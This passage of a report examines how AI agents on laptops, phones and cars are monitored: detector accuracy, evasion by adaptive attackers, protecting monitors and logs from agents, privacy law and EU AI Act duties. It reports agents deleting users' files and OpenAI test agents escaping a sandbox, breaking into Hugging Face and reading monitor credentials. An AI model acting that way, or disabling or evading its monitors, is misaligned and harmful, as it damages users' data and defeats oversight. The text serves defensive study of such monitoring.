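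In a test on 252 harmless files and 84 malicious ones, ModelShield raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the malicious files, or 56%. Ali and Case explain the 37 misses as follows:

- 23 files ran without doing anything harmful that the tool could observe, and 16 of these only printed a message.
- Nine needed software packages or an operating system that the test machine didn't have. ModelShield caught five of these after the researchers installed the missing packages.
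- Four failed before their malicious code could do anything.
- One contained no malicious code and had the wrong label.

ModelShield raised a flag every time it recorded one of its harmful patterns. Its misses still matter, because a file that does nothing on the test machine might be harmful on someone else's. Scanners that inspect a file without running it missed fewer malicious files but raised more false alarms. PickleScan caught 79 of the 84 malicious files with 16 false alarms, and ModelAudit caught 82 with 91.

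Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One posed as a language model but gave an outside server control of a command line on the user's machine, and people had downloaded it 108 times in three days.

This larger scan has no reported false alarm count. The earlier result of zero false alarms in 252 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.2%, which would mean some 1,700 false alarms among 145,000 models.

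The researchers also checked 10,000 of the models with the scanners that inspect files without running them. Together, these scanners flagged 565 models, but manual checks confirmed only eight as malicious. That precision of 1.4% shows that the base-rate problem occurs in practice. ModelShield caught five of the eight.

### Why the narrower task is easier

Unlike a coding agent, a model file very rarely needs to start a command line or contact an unknown server. ModelShield can therefore treat certain combinations of actions as harmful without knowing anything about the user.

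ModelShield also identifies when the activity begins and which system calls belong to the model. Ali and Case describe earlier work by Casey and colleagues that recorded system calls during loading without linking them to the model. Of the models it flagged, 84% were harmless. Linking calls to their source helps less with a compromised agent, because the agent makes both the legitimate and the malicious changes.

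ModelShield can also take longer than a live monitor could. It takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is fine for a website checking uploads or a person checking a download before using it. A monitor that delayed each of an agent's commands by 12 seconds would make the agent very annoying to use. ModelShield's results are good evidence that system calls can reveal malicious code, but not that a monitor can supervise an agent at work with similarly few false alarms.

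### Attackers who adapt

Detection rates measured on a fixed set of attacks may be too high, because real attackers can adjust their methods. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector.

In their own experiment, they altered recorded attacks by changing one property that an attacker could control. The simple classifier's catch rate fell from 77% to 3%, and another detector's fell from 68% to zero. They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still work, and on AgentDojo the same change made the simple classifier slightly better at catching attacks. The drop is therefore a reason to distrust detectors that rely on superficial clues, but not an estimate of what attackers would achieve.

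Detectors that look for harmful effects may be harder to evade. Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 29 published ways of disguising malicious model files, and it caught all of them because the disguises didn't change what the code did once it ran. Code that stays inactive during the test can still go undetected.

### Missing evidence from ordinary devices

Chen and colleagues expect their general finding to hold on macOS and Windows, because agents there can also use the same permissions for good and bad changes. But they don't expect the measured rates to apply, because those systems record different events. All the attacks in their study targeted the agent's own files, so the results don't show how often a detector would catch an agent deleting its user's home directory, or how often it would interrupt a clean-up the user wanted.

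The Windows experiment by Canale and Soulis fills little of this gap. They used one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless programs. Their detector doesn't judge whether an agent is doing harm. When an agent worked only intermittently, a single scan found it about one time in three. They consider the test too small to rank detectors.

Neither experiment followed people using their own computers or included a phone. A more useful study would run detectors silently on volunteers' laptops and phones for several months and report the number of alarms per device per week. It would have to include software updates, newly installed apps and changes in what people ask their agents to do. Someone would also need to review a random sample of the sessions without alarms to estimate how much harm the detectors had missed.

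## What happens after an alarm, and who sees the record?

When harmful sessions are rare, most alarms are false, so anyone designing a response has to consider its effect on harmless work as well as the harm it prevents. The right response depends on how long the AI system can safely wait and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

### Responses on a laptop and in a car

| Response | When it has to happen | Cost of a false alarm with a coding agent | Cost of a false alarm in a moving car |
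|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | At any time | Almost none | Almost none |
| Ask the user | Before the action, which waits for an answer | An interruption, or a night's idle time | A distracted driver, who may answer too late |
| Block the action | Before it takes effect, often within milliseconds | One failed step | A steering or braking command that never arrives |
| Stop the process | While the harm is still under way | Half-finished work | Sudden loss of assistance |
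| Cut network access | Before data leaves | Failed downloads, and no replies from a remote model | Loss of online services; driving should continue if the model is on board |
| Restore earlier files | Minutes to days later | Loss of newer work | No help with a collision |

Asking the user suits a coding agent because most commands can wait for an answer. Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent* (2026) describes planned Windows prompts for apps that request access to files, the camera or the microphone. Windows will record each decision so that the user can change it later. But prompts help only if users can recognise a bad request. Nick Davidov had approved a deletion shortly before Claude Cowork removed his family's photographs. Someone who gets 30 prompts a day will also probably start approving them without reading them.

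Blocking an action completely is hard. Chen and colleagues tested six ways for an agent to alter its memory file. Making the file read-only stopped the agent from overwriting it, adding to it or shortening it, but the agent could still delete the file, replace it, or give itself permission to write again. Three stronger Linux controls stopped all six methods, but they also blocked an update the operator had approved.

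Stopping the whole process can leave a folder half moved or a database half converted. It also doesn't stop a job the agent has already scheduled with cron.

Cutting an agent's network access can stop it from stealing data but may not stop it from deleting files. An agent that relies on a remote model will soon halt because it can't get its next instruction, but one with a local model can keep deleting. Windows 11 now includes Microsoft Execution Containers, a feature that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Jornal do Commercio's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) reports that the feature already supports Codex and GitHub Copilot, with Anthropic's tools to follow.

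A moving car can't pause while someone considers an alarm. At 100 km/h, it travels about 28 metres every second. If the monitor blocks a steering command, the car needs a replacement. If the car brakes hard because of a false alarm, the vehicle behind may hit it.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before the car begins braking to a stop by itself. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in that time. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's usual limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 7 seconds and 96 metres. A monitor in a car must therefore be able to hand control to either an attentive driver or a simpler backup system that can keep the car in its lane while it slows down.

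### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

An agent usually runs under its user's account and can change anything the user can. If the monitor uses the same account, the agent can stop it, edit its rules or delete its log. This can happen without an attacker. The command that ran on Matt Shumer's Mac targeted his whole home directory, so it would also have targeted any log or backup stored there.

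The monitor, its rules and its backups should therefore belong to a separate account that the agent can't write to. Chen and colleagues found that after ordinary damage to an agent's files, they could restore them from a backup under either the agent's account or a separate one. When an attack also targeted the backups, only the one under the separate account survived. They then tried eight kinds of attack against protected backups and recovered the exact original files each time.

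This protection disappears if the user gives the agent administrator rights, as people sometimes do to save time.

### What a restored backup loses

Restoring a backup also removes legitimate changes made since that backup. If backups run at regular intervals, the average loss is half an interval plus the time it takes someone to notice the problem. With hourly backups, a user who notices a deletion immediately loses about half an hour of work. With daily backups, a user who takes nine days to notice a poisoned memory file loses about nine and a half days of updates.

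To limit the loss, someone has to find the last clean copy. A recent backup may already contain the attacker's text, and restoring an older one loses more good work. The last clean copy is harder to find if the attacker made many small changes, because there may be no obvious moment when the damage began.

The loss also depends on what the agent does. Chen and colleagues examined 236 harmless sessions and found that the agent changed its own memory, instructions or settings in 150 of them. Rolling back one session would often discard something useful, though in the median session it would affect only one file. They didn't estimate the loss over longer periods, because an agent may change the same file repeatedly.

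Restoring files can also overwrite evidence, so an investigator should copy the damaged files first.

### Signed logs and hardware attestation

A separate account protects a log from the agent, but it doesn't prove to anyone else that the log is intact. A signed log can help. The monitor hashes each entry and repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree with that last hash as its root. It signs the root with a key that the agent can't read. Changing any old entry would change the root, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of the root could detect the alteration.

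*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions in a Merkle tree and can hold risky ones until a person approves them. The tree lets a reviewer check one entry without reading the entire log. Zhang reports that for 10,000 entries, the reviewer needs 448 bytes of proof, made up of one 32-byte hash for each of the tree's 14 levels. PunkGo's median delay was under 1.3 milliseconds per action, which few users would notice.

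Zhang, an independent researcher, doesn't claim that PunkGo can resist someone with full administrator access, who could stop it and rebuild the whole tree. Defending against that would require protected hardware and a copy of the root stored elsewhere, and PunkGo doesn't use either yet. The log can also contain false information, because when an agent runs a command, PunkGo stores the hash of the result that the agent's software submits, whether or not that result is true.

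Hardware attestation provides evidence of which software is running. As a computer starts, it stores hashes of its software in a security chip. The chip signs these hashes with a key that never leaves the chip, and a server compares them with the hashes of approved software. This comparison can reveal that an attacker has replaced the monitor, but only if the monitor is among the programs the computer hashes.

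Microsoft is testing a related feature called Windows Baseline Protection. According to Mynavi News' *Windows 11に新セキュリティ機能、設定によってはアプリが起動できなくなる可能性* (2026), it checks eight protections already in Windows 11 and gives apps a pass-or-fail result and a hardware-backed token that a server can verify. The checks include secure start-up and the use of trusted drivers, but none confirms that an AI monitor is running. General release is due in 2027.

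This check can also harm honest users. Microsoft once told gamers they could improve performance by switching off memory integrity, one of the eight protections. Anyone who followed that advice would now fail the check, which could stop an app from starting.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Deep access helps a monitor protect itself and stop harmful actions early, but it also makes the monitor's faults more dangerous. CrowdStrike's Falcon, an endpoint detection and response product, watches the programs on a device and can stop them. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Falcon a routine update that, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), was meant to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques. Windows computers that received it began to crash.

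CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of Falcon detection rule that had 21 fields, when the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never had to read it. A rule in the July update required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read the missing 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed. Because this happened in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

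CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mismatch because its tests accepted anything in the last field, and the tool that checked new rules was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. The company treated the update as configuration data and didn't release it in stages. A staged release could have revealed the problem on a small number of machines first.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services, such as airlines, banks and hospitals. CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online. The update was only meant to improve data collection, so even a monitor that only records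 can do great damage if it runs in the kernel.

CrowdStrike has since added staged releases and given customers more control over when updates arrive. In November 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced a new recovery tool for Windows and said its security partners would have to release updates gradually and watch for problems. It also promised a platform that would let security products work outside the kernel. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* gives 17 November 2026 as the platform's general release date.

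IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* explains that Windows now reports activity involving files, processes, the registry (its settings database) and other system objects to a security product that runs like an ordinary app. The product can request that Windows block some actions, and Windows can recover if the product or one of its rules causes problems at start-up. The first products are due in late 2026, and CrowdStrike's is due in early 2027. CrowdStrike also intends to keep its kernel protections, which Microsoft still allows.

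Security software has reasons to keep some kernel access, and an AI monitor would face the same trade-off. Before the new platform's release, Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich told CIO Dive that a kernel driver could end a process before it did anything, while an ordinary program learned of the process only afterwards and might be too slow. The new blocking function should help in the cases it supports. Jeff Tang, another expert, warned that a security program outside the kernel has the same powers as malware, which can try to shut it down.

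### An audit of Apple, Android and Microsoft features

Telemetry about an agent also contains information about its owner. A record of prompts, files and websites may reveal an illness, a job search or the secret of a friend who never agreed to be monitored. Running the model on the device reduces how much data leaves it, but doesn't determine what the software collects or how long it keeps the data.

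In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) examined this problem in four features. Apple Foundation Models lets apps use Apple's on-device model. Private Cloud Compute handles some Apple AI requests on Apple's servers. Android AICore runs Google's small Gemini Nano model on phones. Microsoft Recall saves snapshots of the screen so users can search their past activity.

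The study used 24 public sources, mostly the companies' own documents, and did not include tests on devices. It rated each feature in five areas. A feature was rated level 0 in an area if there was evidence that a control was missing, level 1 if there was a broad control, level 2 if there was a control specific to the feature, and level 3 if there was an enforced control with test evidence. The rating was "undetermined" if the documents left an important point open.

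| Feature | Limits on data access | Separation of contexts | Memory and retention | Control of tools and outside connections | Accountability and user control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore / Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

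The ratings describe how well public documents support each company's claims, so they can't show which product is most private. For instance, Recall and Private Cloud Compute have identical scores, although Recall is designed to keep snapshots and Private Cloud Compute is designed to discard requests. The undetermined column matters most for monitoring because it covers whether users learn when a feature uses a tool or sends data elsewhere.

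Both authors work at Google, which makes one of the four features. They state that the study isn't an official company assessment and used no confidential information. As a check, one author and a Google colleague rated four features separately and agreed on 19 of 20 ratings. They disagreed only on AICore's accountability, and the final table uses the colleague's less favourable rating. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because 12 of the ratings were in areas where all the features scored the same. A repeat by people outside the three companies would be more convincing.

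### A smaller record for investigators

Chung and Badhe also propose a record for comparing many devices without collecting private content. Its fields are:

- **Comparison group:** the feature, region, policy version, type of task and test.
- **Release:** the software build.
- **Event:** an event number and type, a coded recipient, and a reference to related evidence.
- **Coverage:** whether the system observed the event, missed it or didn't try to collect it.

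The central record excludes messages, screenshots and facts inferred about the user. Each recipient's code comes from a secret key that changes between comparison periods, so it is hard to track one recipient over time. Reports also leave out groups below a minimum size. The coverage field keeps an analyst from mistaking a device that sends no data for a safe one, which is especially useful if an agent has disabled its monitor.

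If an update caused an assistant to send data to a new server without telling users, the record could show the new recipient, the missing notice and the build responsible, but not what the assistant sent. It might also omit an attack on one person, because that person's group could be too small to report. Chung and Badhe haven't collected any events with this design, so its detection rate and cost are unknown.

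### Local storage, aggregation and differential privacy

Keeping the full record only on the device gives the owner the most detail and the developer the least. An investigator elsewhere can't see that many other devices had the same fault, and may lose the evidence if the device is damaged. Local storage doesn't necessarily keep the record private either. Chung and Badhe point out that an abusive partner might search a shared device, and that a journalist or doctor might have to hand over local records. As a compromise, CrowdStrike's product filters and combines telemetry on each device before using it in central analysis.

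Aggregation means sending totals, such as the number of blocked deletions per software version. The developer can see that a new version causes more problems, but can't reconstruct an individual case. A total that covers very few people can still expose someone. If only one employee in an office uses an agent, that office's total is a record of her use alone.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits this exposure by adding random noise. For any two sets of data *D* and *D*′ that differ by one device, and any set of possible results *S*, a method *M* must satisfy:

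P( *M*(*D*) ∈ *S* ) ≤ exp(ε) × P( *M*(*D*′) ∈ *S* )

With a smaller ε, one device can change the result less, so its owner has more privacy. Suppose 30 of 10,000 devices block a dangerous deletion in a week, and each device counts at most once. A trusted server can add Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to the count. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the developer still sees a figure close to 30.

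If users don't trust the server, each device can add the noise itself. At ε = 1, a device reports the truth 73% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The developer can correct for this known error rate, but the corrected count has a standard deviation of about 96, which is too large to detect the 30 cases. With 10 million devices and 30,000 cases, the standard deviation would be about 3,000, and the problem would be detectable.

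Both versions can reveal a common fault while hiding which devices had it, so an investigator who wants to help a particular victim needs that person's local log. Repeated reports also weaken the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest accounting, 52 weekly reports at ε = 1 add up to ε = 52, which is a very weak guarantee.

### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most telemetry that a company can link to a person, including through a device number. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the person. Under the regulation's preamble, network and information security counts as a legitimate interest, including for providers of security products, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate. The company must also explain what it collects, collect no more than it needs,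 and delete the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose. Health information and other sensitive data need an additional justification, which makes compliance harder for a monitor that reads whole conversations, since they may contain such data.

The GDPR generally does not apply to someone who monitors an agent on a home laptop for purely personal reasons, but it does apply to the company that supplies the monitor and receives its data.

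Separately, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive generally requires a company to get the user's consent before storing information on a device or gaining access to information there, even if the information isn't personal. The main exception relevant to monitoring covers storage or access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted guidelines in 2024 that treat software as gaining access when it sends information produced on the device to a server.

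A security service that someone installs to detect dangerous agents has a fairly good case for this exception. A developer that collects the same telemetry to improve its assistant would probably need consent. Anonymous totals might fall outside the GDPR, but collecting them could still require consent under the directive because they come from the device. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an explicit exception for keeping a requested service or the user's device secure.

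European data protection authorities have long held that an employee's consent is seldom valid, because the employer's power leaves employees less free to refuse. An employer therefore usually needs another legal basis under the GDPR, and must tell staff about the monitoring and keep it proportionate. Countries can add their own rules. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

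The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, considered workplace monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* in 2017. An employer had read an engineer's private messages and dismissed him for personal use of a work account. The court found that the country had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian courts hadn't established whether he had been told in advance how far the monitoring would go. It also asked whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method.

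A less intrusive method for monitoring a coding agent might record file deletions and network connections but not the employee's prompts. That would keep a question about a medical condition, for example, out of the employer's log. But it would also remove the best evidence of what the employee asked the agent to do, which a detector needs to recognise authorised work. The employer could keep prompts on the laptop and open them only after a serious alarm, under rules that staff know beforehand and that forbid using the record to judge their performance.

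## Who monitors AI on devices today?

Employers can buy products built to monitor AI agents on their staff's laptops. People who use the same agents on personal laptops have few ready-made options, and phone owners have almost none. Monitoring depends mostly on who controls the device, because that person or company decides which software may observe it.

### Company laptops

Several security companies released monitors for AI agents in 2026. Some try to close the semantic gap by joining the agent's own trace to the operating system's record. SentinelOne's Singularity Agentic Detection and Response sends every agent event to a central store, where an analyst can follow a single chain from the user's request, through the assistant and the tool it called, to a file or process, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents*. Sysdig AI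 Defense collects events in the kernel and also records each tool call, with its arguments, from the software that runs the agent. In early use, Sysdig found about seven processes in the kernel's record for every action in an agent's log, as Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports. A company that kept only the agents' logs would therefore have no direct record of most of the processes that ran.

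Both products can act as well as record. SentinelOne says its monitor blocks prompt injections and credential theft before the action runs, and can halt one agent while the rest of a job continues. It also flags "intent drift", a gap between what the user asked for and what the agent did. Sysdig's monitor compares each action with the company's policy, then allows it, holds it for approval or blocks it. If a forbidden action gets through, the monitor kills the process.

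Sysdig also considers which system a credential gives access to. It treats an agent reading a test system's password as noise, but an agent reading the live system's key as an incident. Chen and colleagues found that system calls lack this kind of context, and a company is well placed to supply it because it knows which of its systems matter.

These products are designed for customers with an IT department. Help Net Security's *Operant AI Endpoint Protector secures AI agents and MCP tools* describes how Operant's Endpoint Protector runs on macOS, Windows and Linux, and how companies install it with the tools they already use to manage thousands of laptops. It can keep prompts and agent traces inside the customer's own systems, where the employer can see them but Operant can't.

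Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for businesses, checks the user's prompt to an AI agent, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. It does this through hooks, which are points where the agent's software lets an outside program inspect an action and step in. Microsoft calls each scan a fast check "rather than continuous monitoring of the agent process". Administrators can have Defender block what it detects or only record it, and Microsoft recommends recording first to find out how accurate the detections are.

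In June 2026 this feature was still in preview. Defender could find more than 20 kinds of local agent on Windows and macOS, but Microsoft offered blocking for only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, and planned to add OpenClaw and Codex. The analyst Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, calls the protected range "narrow but important" and notes that users need a particular business licence. The feature also targets only prompt injection. The command that deleted Matt Shumer's files came from the model's own mistake, so there was no planted instruction for a scan to find.

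### Sellers' claims and independent tests

The performance claims for these products come from the companies that sell them. SentinelOne says its product catches and stops an agent that acts outside its intent, just as it would any other threat. But neither its announcement nor Sysdig's gives a true or false positive rate.

Sysdig's product grew out of Falco, which raised many false alarms when Chen and colleagues tested it with a single rule. AI Defense also uses the agent's tool calls and the customer's policies, so it could do much better, but there seems to be no independent evidence that it does.

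Independent laboratories test endpoint security against conventional attacks. AV-Comparatives ran a 14-stage attack against a Bitdefender product and examined how it behaved with background noise (*EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026*, 2026). SE Labs tested products from 15 vendors, including Microsoft, against threats that included targeted attacks using well-established techniques (AMTSO, *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection*, 2026). No laboratory appears to have published a comparable test of the new agent monitors.

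### How many organisations monitor their agents?

Most organisations probably don't watch what their agents do at run time, though the survey evidence is weak. Gravitee, a software vendor, surveyed 919 executives and practitioners for a 2026 report. Only 21% had runtime visibility into their agents' actions, according to OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds*. Yet 82% of executives said their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions. In the past year, 88% of those surveyed had a security incident involving agents, by their own report. If the 21% and the 88% both refer to all respondents, at least two-thirds had an incident but lacked runtime visibility.

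Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that a much higher share, 57%, use observability once their agents are in operation. Observability is a looser term for collecting technical data from running software. A company can collect response times and error counts without recording which files an agent changed, so the two surveys don't necessarily conflict.

Neither figure is specific to laptops or phones, and neither measures anomaly detection, which also needs a baseline of normal behaviour. A security officer at Exabeam writes in a TechRadar opinion piece, *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, that most organisations have little understanding of what is normal for an agent. Exabeam sells products that detect unusual behaviour, so it has an interest in saying this, but researchers have also found it hard to establish a baseline for agents.

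### What developers monitor on their own servers

Developers of hosted models can check requests and replies on their own servers. OpenAI uses systems that detect potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks and block them before they reach the model. These systems target misuse, so a request to tidy some folders should not trigger them.

OpenAI monitors its own work more closely. It has long monitored its staff's coding agents by checking their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. After the Hugging Face attack, it extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The monitors also examine the agents' tool use, looking for deception, data theft and destructive behaviour. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

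For agents on customers' machines, OpenAI recommends auto-review, in which a second model reads tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But on a customer's laptop, the feature has to be turned on, and the user decides whether to approve the calls it asks about. If the user has already given the agent full access, there may also be few permission requests to review.

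### The Hugging Face attack

A developer can miss an attack by its own AI agents even when it runs them on machines it controls. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents got out through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, while trying to solve their test tasks, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had likely carried it out.

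One of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alarm well before this, on 27 June, when it detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to agents using the package service as a message board and a route through the network, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This may be true, but OpenAI is judging the monitor on an attack it already knows about, and staff let the test continue after receiving the June alarm.

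The agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios, these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Reading a sensor's credentials isn't the same as switching it off, but it is a reason to doubt Sysdig's claim that its kernel record is safe from tampering by a rogue agent, at least if the agent has full control of the machine.

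The agents ran in OpenAI's research environment, not on consumer devices, and without some of the safeguards in its public products. The comparison with a home computer is still discouraging, because few households have the detailed logs or on-call security team that OpenAI had.

### Phones and personal computers

Phones and personal computers keep some records of AI activity, but the records mostly concern privacy and permissions.

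| Feature | What it records | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence report | Requests that the device sends to Apple's AI servers or to outside AI services connected to Apple Intelligence | Requests that a model on the device handles |
| Android AICore | No prompts or answers after processing | The history that a later reviewer would need |
| Windows "Recent activity" | Apps' recent requests to the AI models built into Windows | Requests to models that the user installs separately |
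| Windows agent workspace (preview) | Agents' activities, in a log that Microsoft sets out as a design principle | Agents that run outside the workspace |

Apple's report omits the activity that is most important for monitoring on the device. A model on the device ranks notifications, to use Apple's example, so this work wouldn't appear in the report. According to Apple, the user chooses a period of 15 minutes or seven days and exports the report as a file. For requests to its servers, Apple may collect the approximate size, the feature used and the time taken, but not the content.

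Apple devices have one automatic alarm. Before sending a request to Apple's servers, the device checks a public log to verify the software running there. If it finds an inconsistency, it withholds the request and alerts the user, according to Apple. This could expose a tampered server, but it wouldn't detect a terrible answer from an approved model.

Android keeps even less data. Google says that AICore, the service that runs Gemini Nano on phones, stores no input or output after processing a request. Google's *About Android AICore* adds that the data never goes to Google. AICore has built-in safety filters, and after an update it keeps the old model for up to three days so the phone can switch back if the new one encounters an error. These measures may stop some failures as they happen, but without a history of requests, nobody can later check the answers for drift.

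Windows counts the requests apps make to its built-in AI models, but users can easily misread the privacy page that shows them. In August 2026, a screenshot of the page spread widely as supposed proof that Windows was secretly running AI in the background. Windows Latest's *Windows 11's Text and image generation privacy page showing apps with AI* (2026) explained that the page lists apps that have permission to use the models, and that the screenshot showed zero requests. The activity list covers the last seven days, according to the tutorial *See Text and Image Generation Recent Activity by Apps in Windows 11*. A jump from zero to thousands of requests could be a useful warning, but the user would have to open the page and notice it.

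Microsoft has planned closer supervision for agents that work with a user's files. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes an agent workspace, where an agent gets its own account and desktop, and the user can watch its actions and take over. The workspace was in preview and off by default in December 2025. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists principles for the workspace, including an audit log that reveals tampering.

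The separate account makes it easier to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. It doesn't prevent mistakes in the folders the agent may use, which can include Documents, Desktop and Pictures. A company's administrators can monitor agent accounts with their usual event-log tools, according to Microsoft, but at home the user has to do the monitoring.

In these documents, Apple, Google and Microsoft don't mention anyone reviewing AI activity on personal devices for anomalies. They may do more than they describe, and Chung and Badhe's June 2026 privacy audit also found gaps in the public documents. But the companies' privacy promises rule out some monitoring, such as Google searching for strange answers in data it never receives.

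### Open-weight models at home

If someone runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) entirely on a home computer, the developer doesn't receive the user's requests and so can't check them. The Windows activity page doesn't cover the model either, because Windows didn't supply it. Defender can recognise Ollama Desktop and OpenClaw, but only on devices that an organisation has connected to the service. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) covers how to monitor a self-hosted agent, but it is written for organisations with Microsoft's security tools.

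Outsiders may notice some effects of what an AI agent does on a home computer. A website can detect an attack on itself, and an email provider can detect a flood of messages. But if the agent deletes a folder of photographs stored only on that computer, no outsider will see any sign of it.

That leaves the user. A capable Linux user could install AgentSight or write rules for Falco. On a Mac, the app that launches the agent could use Apple's new function to supervise it, if the app's developer has added the code. The user would have to judge each alarm alone and could switch the monitor off. Doing so is their own business if only their files are at risk, but such a monitor doesn't protect other people from a user who wants the agent to do harm.

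## What do general AI and product security laws require?

General AI and product security laws impose many duties to keep records and report harm, but few to detect anything as it happens. Those few concern security events, certain kinds of content, or users in distress. Most households have nobody to watch an AI agent, so a legislature that wanted monitoring would have to place the duty on the agent's developer, the device maker or a professional user. Whether an existing law does this depends on who must comply, which AI systems it covers, when it starts to apply, and whether it requires a log, a later review or real-time detection.

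### Logs and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its most detailed duties for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act counts recruitment as a high-risk use. If an employer runs an agent on a recruiter's laptop to screen and rank job applicants, the Act places duties on both the provider, which sells the agent under its own name, and the employer, which is the deployer.

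Article 12 requires the provider to build the agent so that it automatically records events throughout its life. The log must help people identify when the agent presents a risk or has changed substantially, and it must support later reviews. The Act specifies what a log must contain at minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. The recruitment agent's provider therefore has to decide whether to record only each applicant's score or also the tool calls and files used to produce it.

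Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the employer to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. If the agent stores its log only on the recruiter's laptop, the employer controls it and the provider has no log to keep. Neither article requires the laptop to send the provider a copy, so on-device AI can comply with both even if its provider never sees the log.

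Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, the employer must stop using it and inform the authorities and either the provider or the distributor. The instructions largely determine how closely the employer must monitor the agent, and could require a live monitor or only a monthly check of a sample of rankings.

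Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, comes closest to requiring anomaly detection. The provider must, "as appropriate and proportionate", enable the people overseeing the system to monitor it, with the aim of "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and to stop it safely. It doesn't require software that raises an alarm, and it sets no time limit.

A person may be quick enough to notice that a recruitment agent is rejecting every applicant from one university, but too slow to stop a script that deletes hundreds of files a second. Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks and autonomy. One could interpret this as requiring automatic alarms for a fast, high-risk agent, but the Act doesn't state that.

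Technical standards may make these duties more specific. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes draft European standards on logging and human oversight, which the standards bodies hoped to complete in the last quarter of 2026. It also concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. If this is right, some agents will need a record detailed enough to reveal drift, but a provider could examine that record afterwards rather than in real time.

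### Reviews after sale and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so the provider can't just wait for complaints. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the article sets no interval for collecting it. A provider could use continuous telemetry from every device or, if the risks are low enough, periodic reports from customers.

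The EU had planned a binding template for the monitoring plan that each provider must write. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act, replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, two providers of similar agents may collect quite different data, which would make their failure rates hard to compare.

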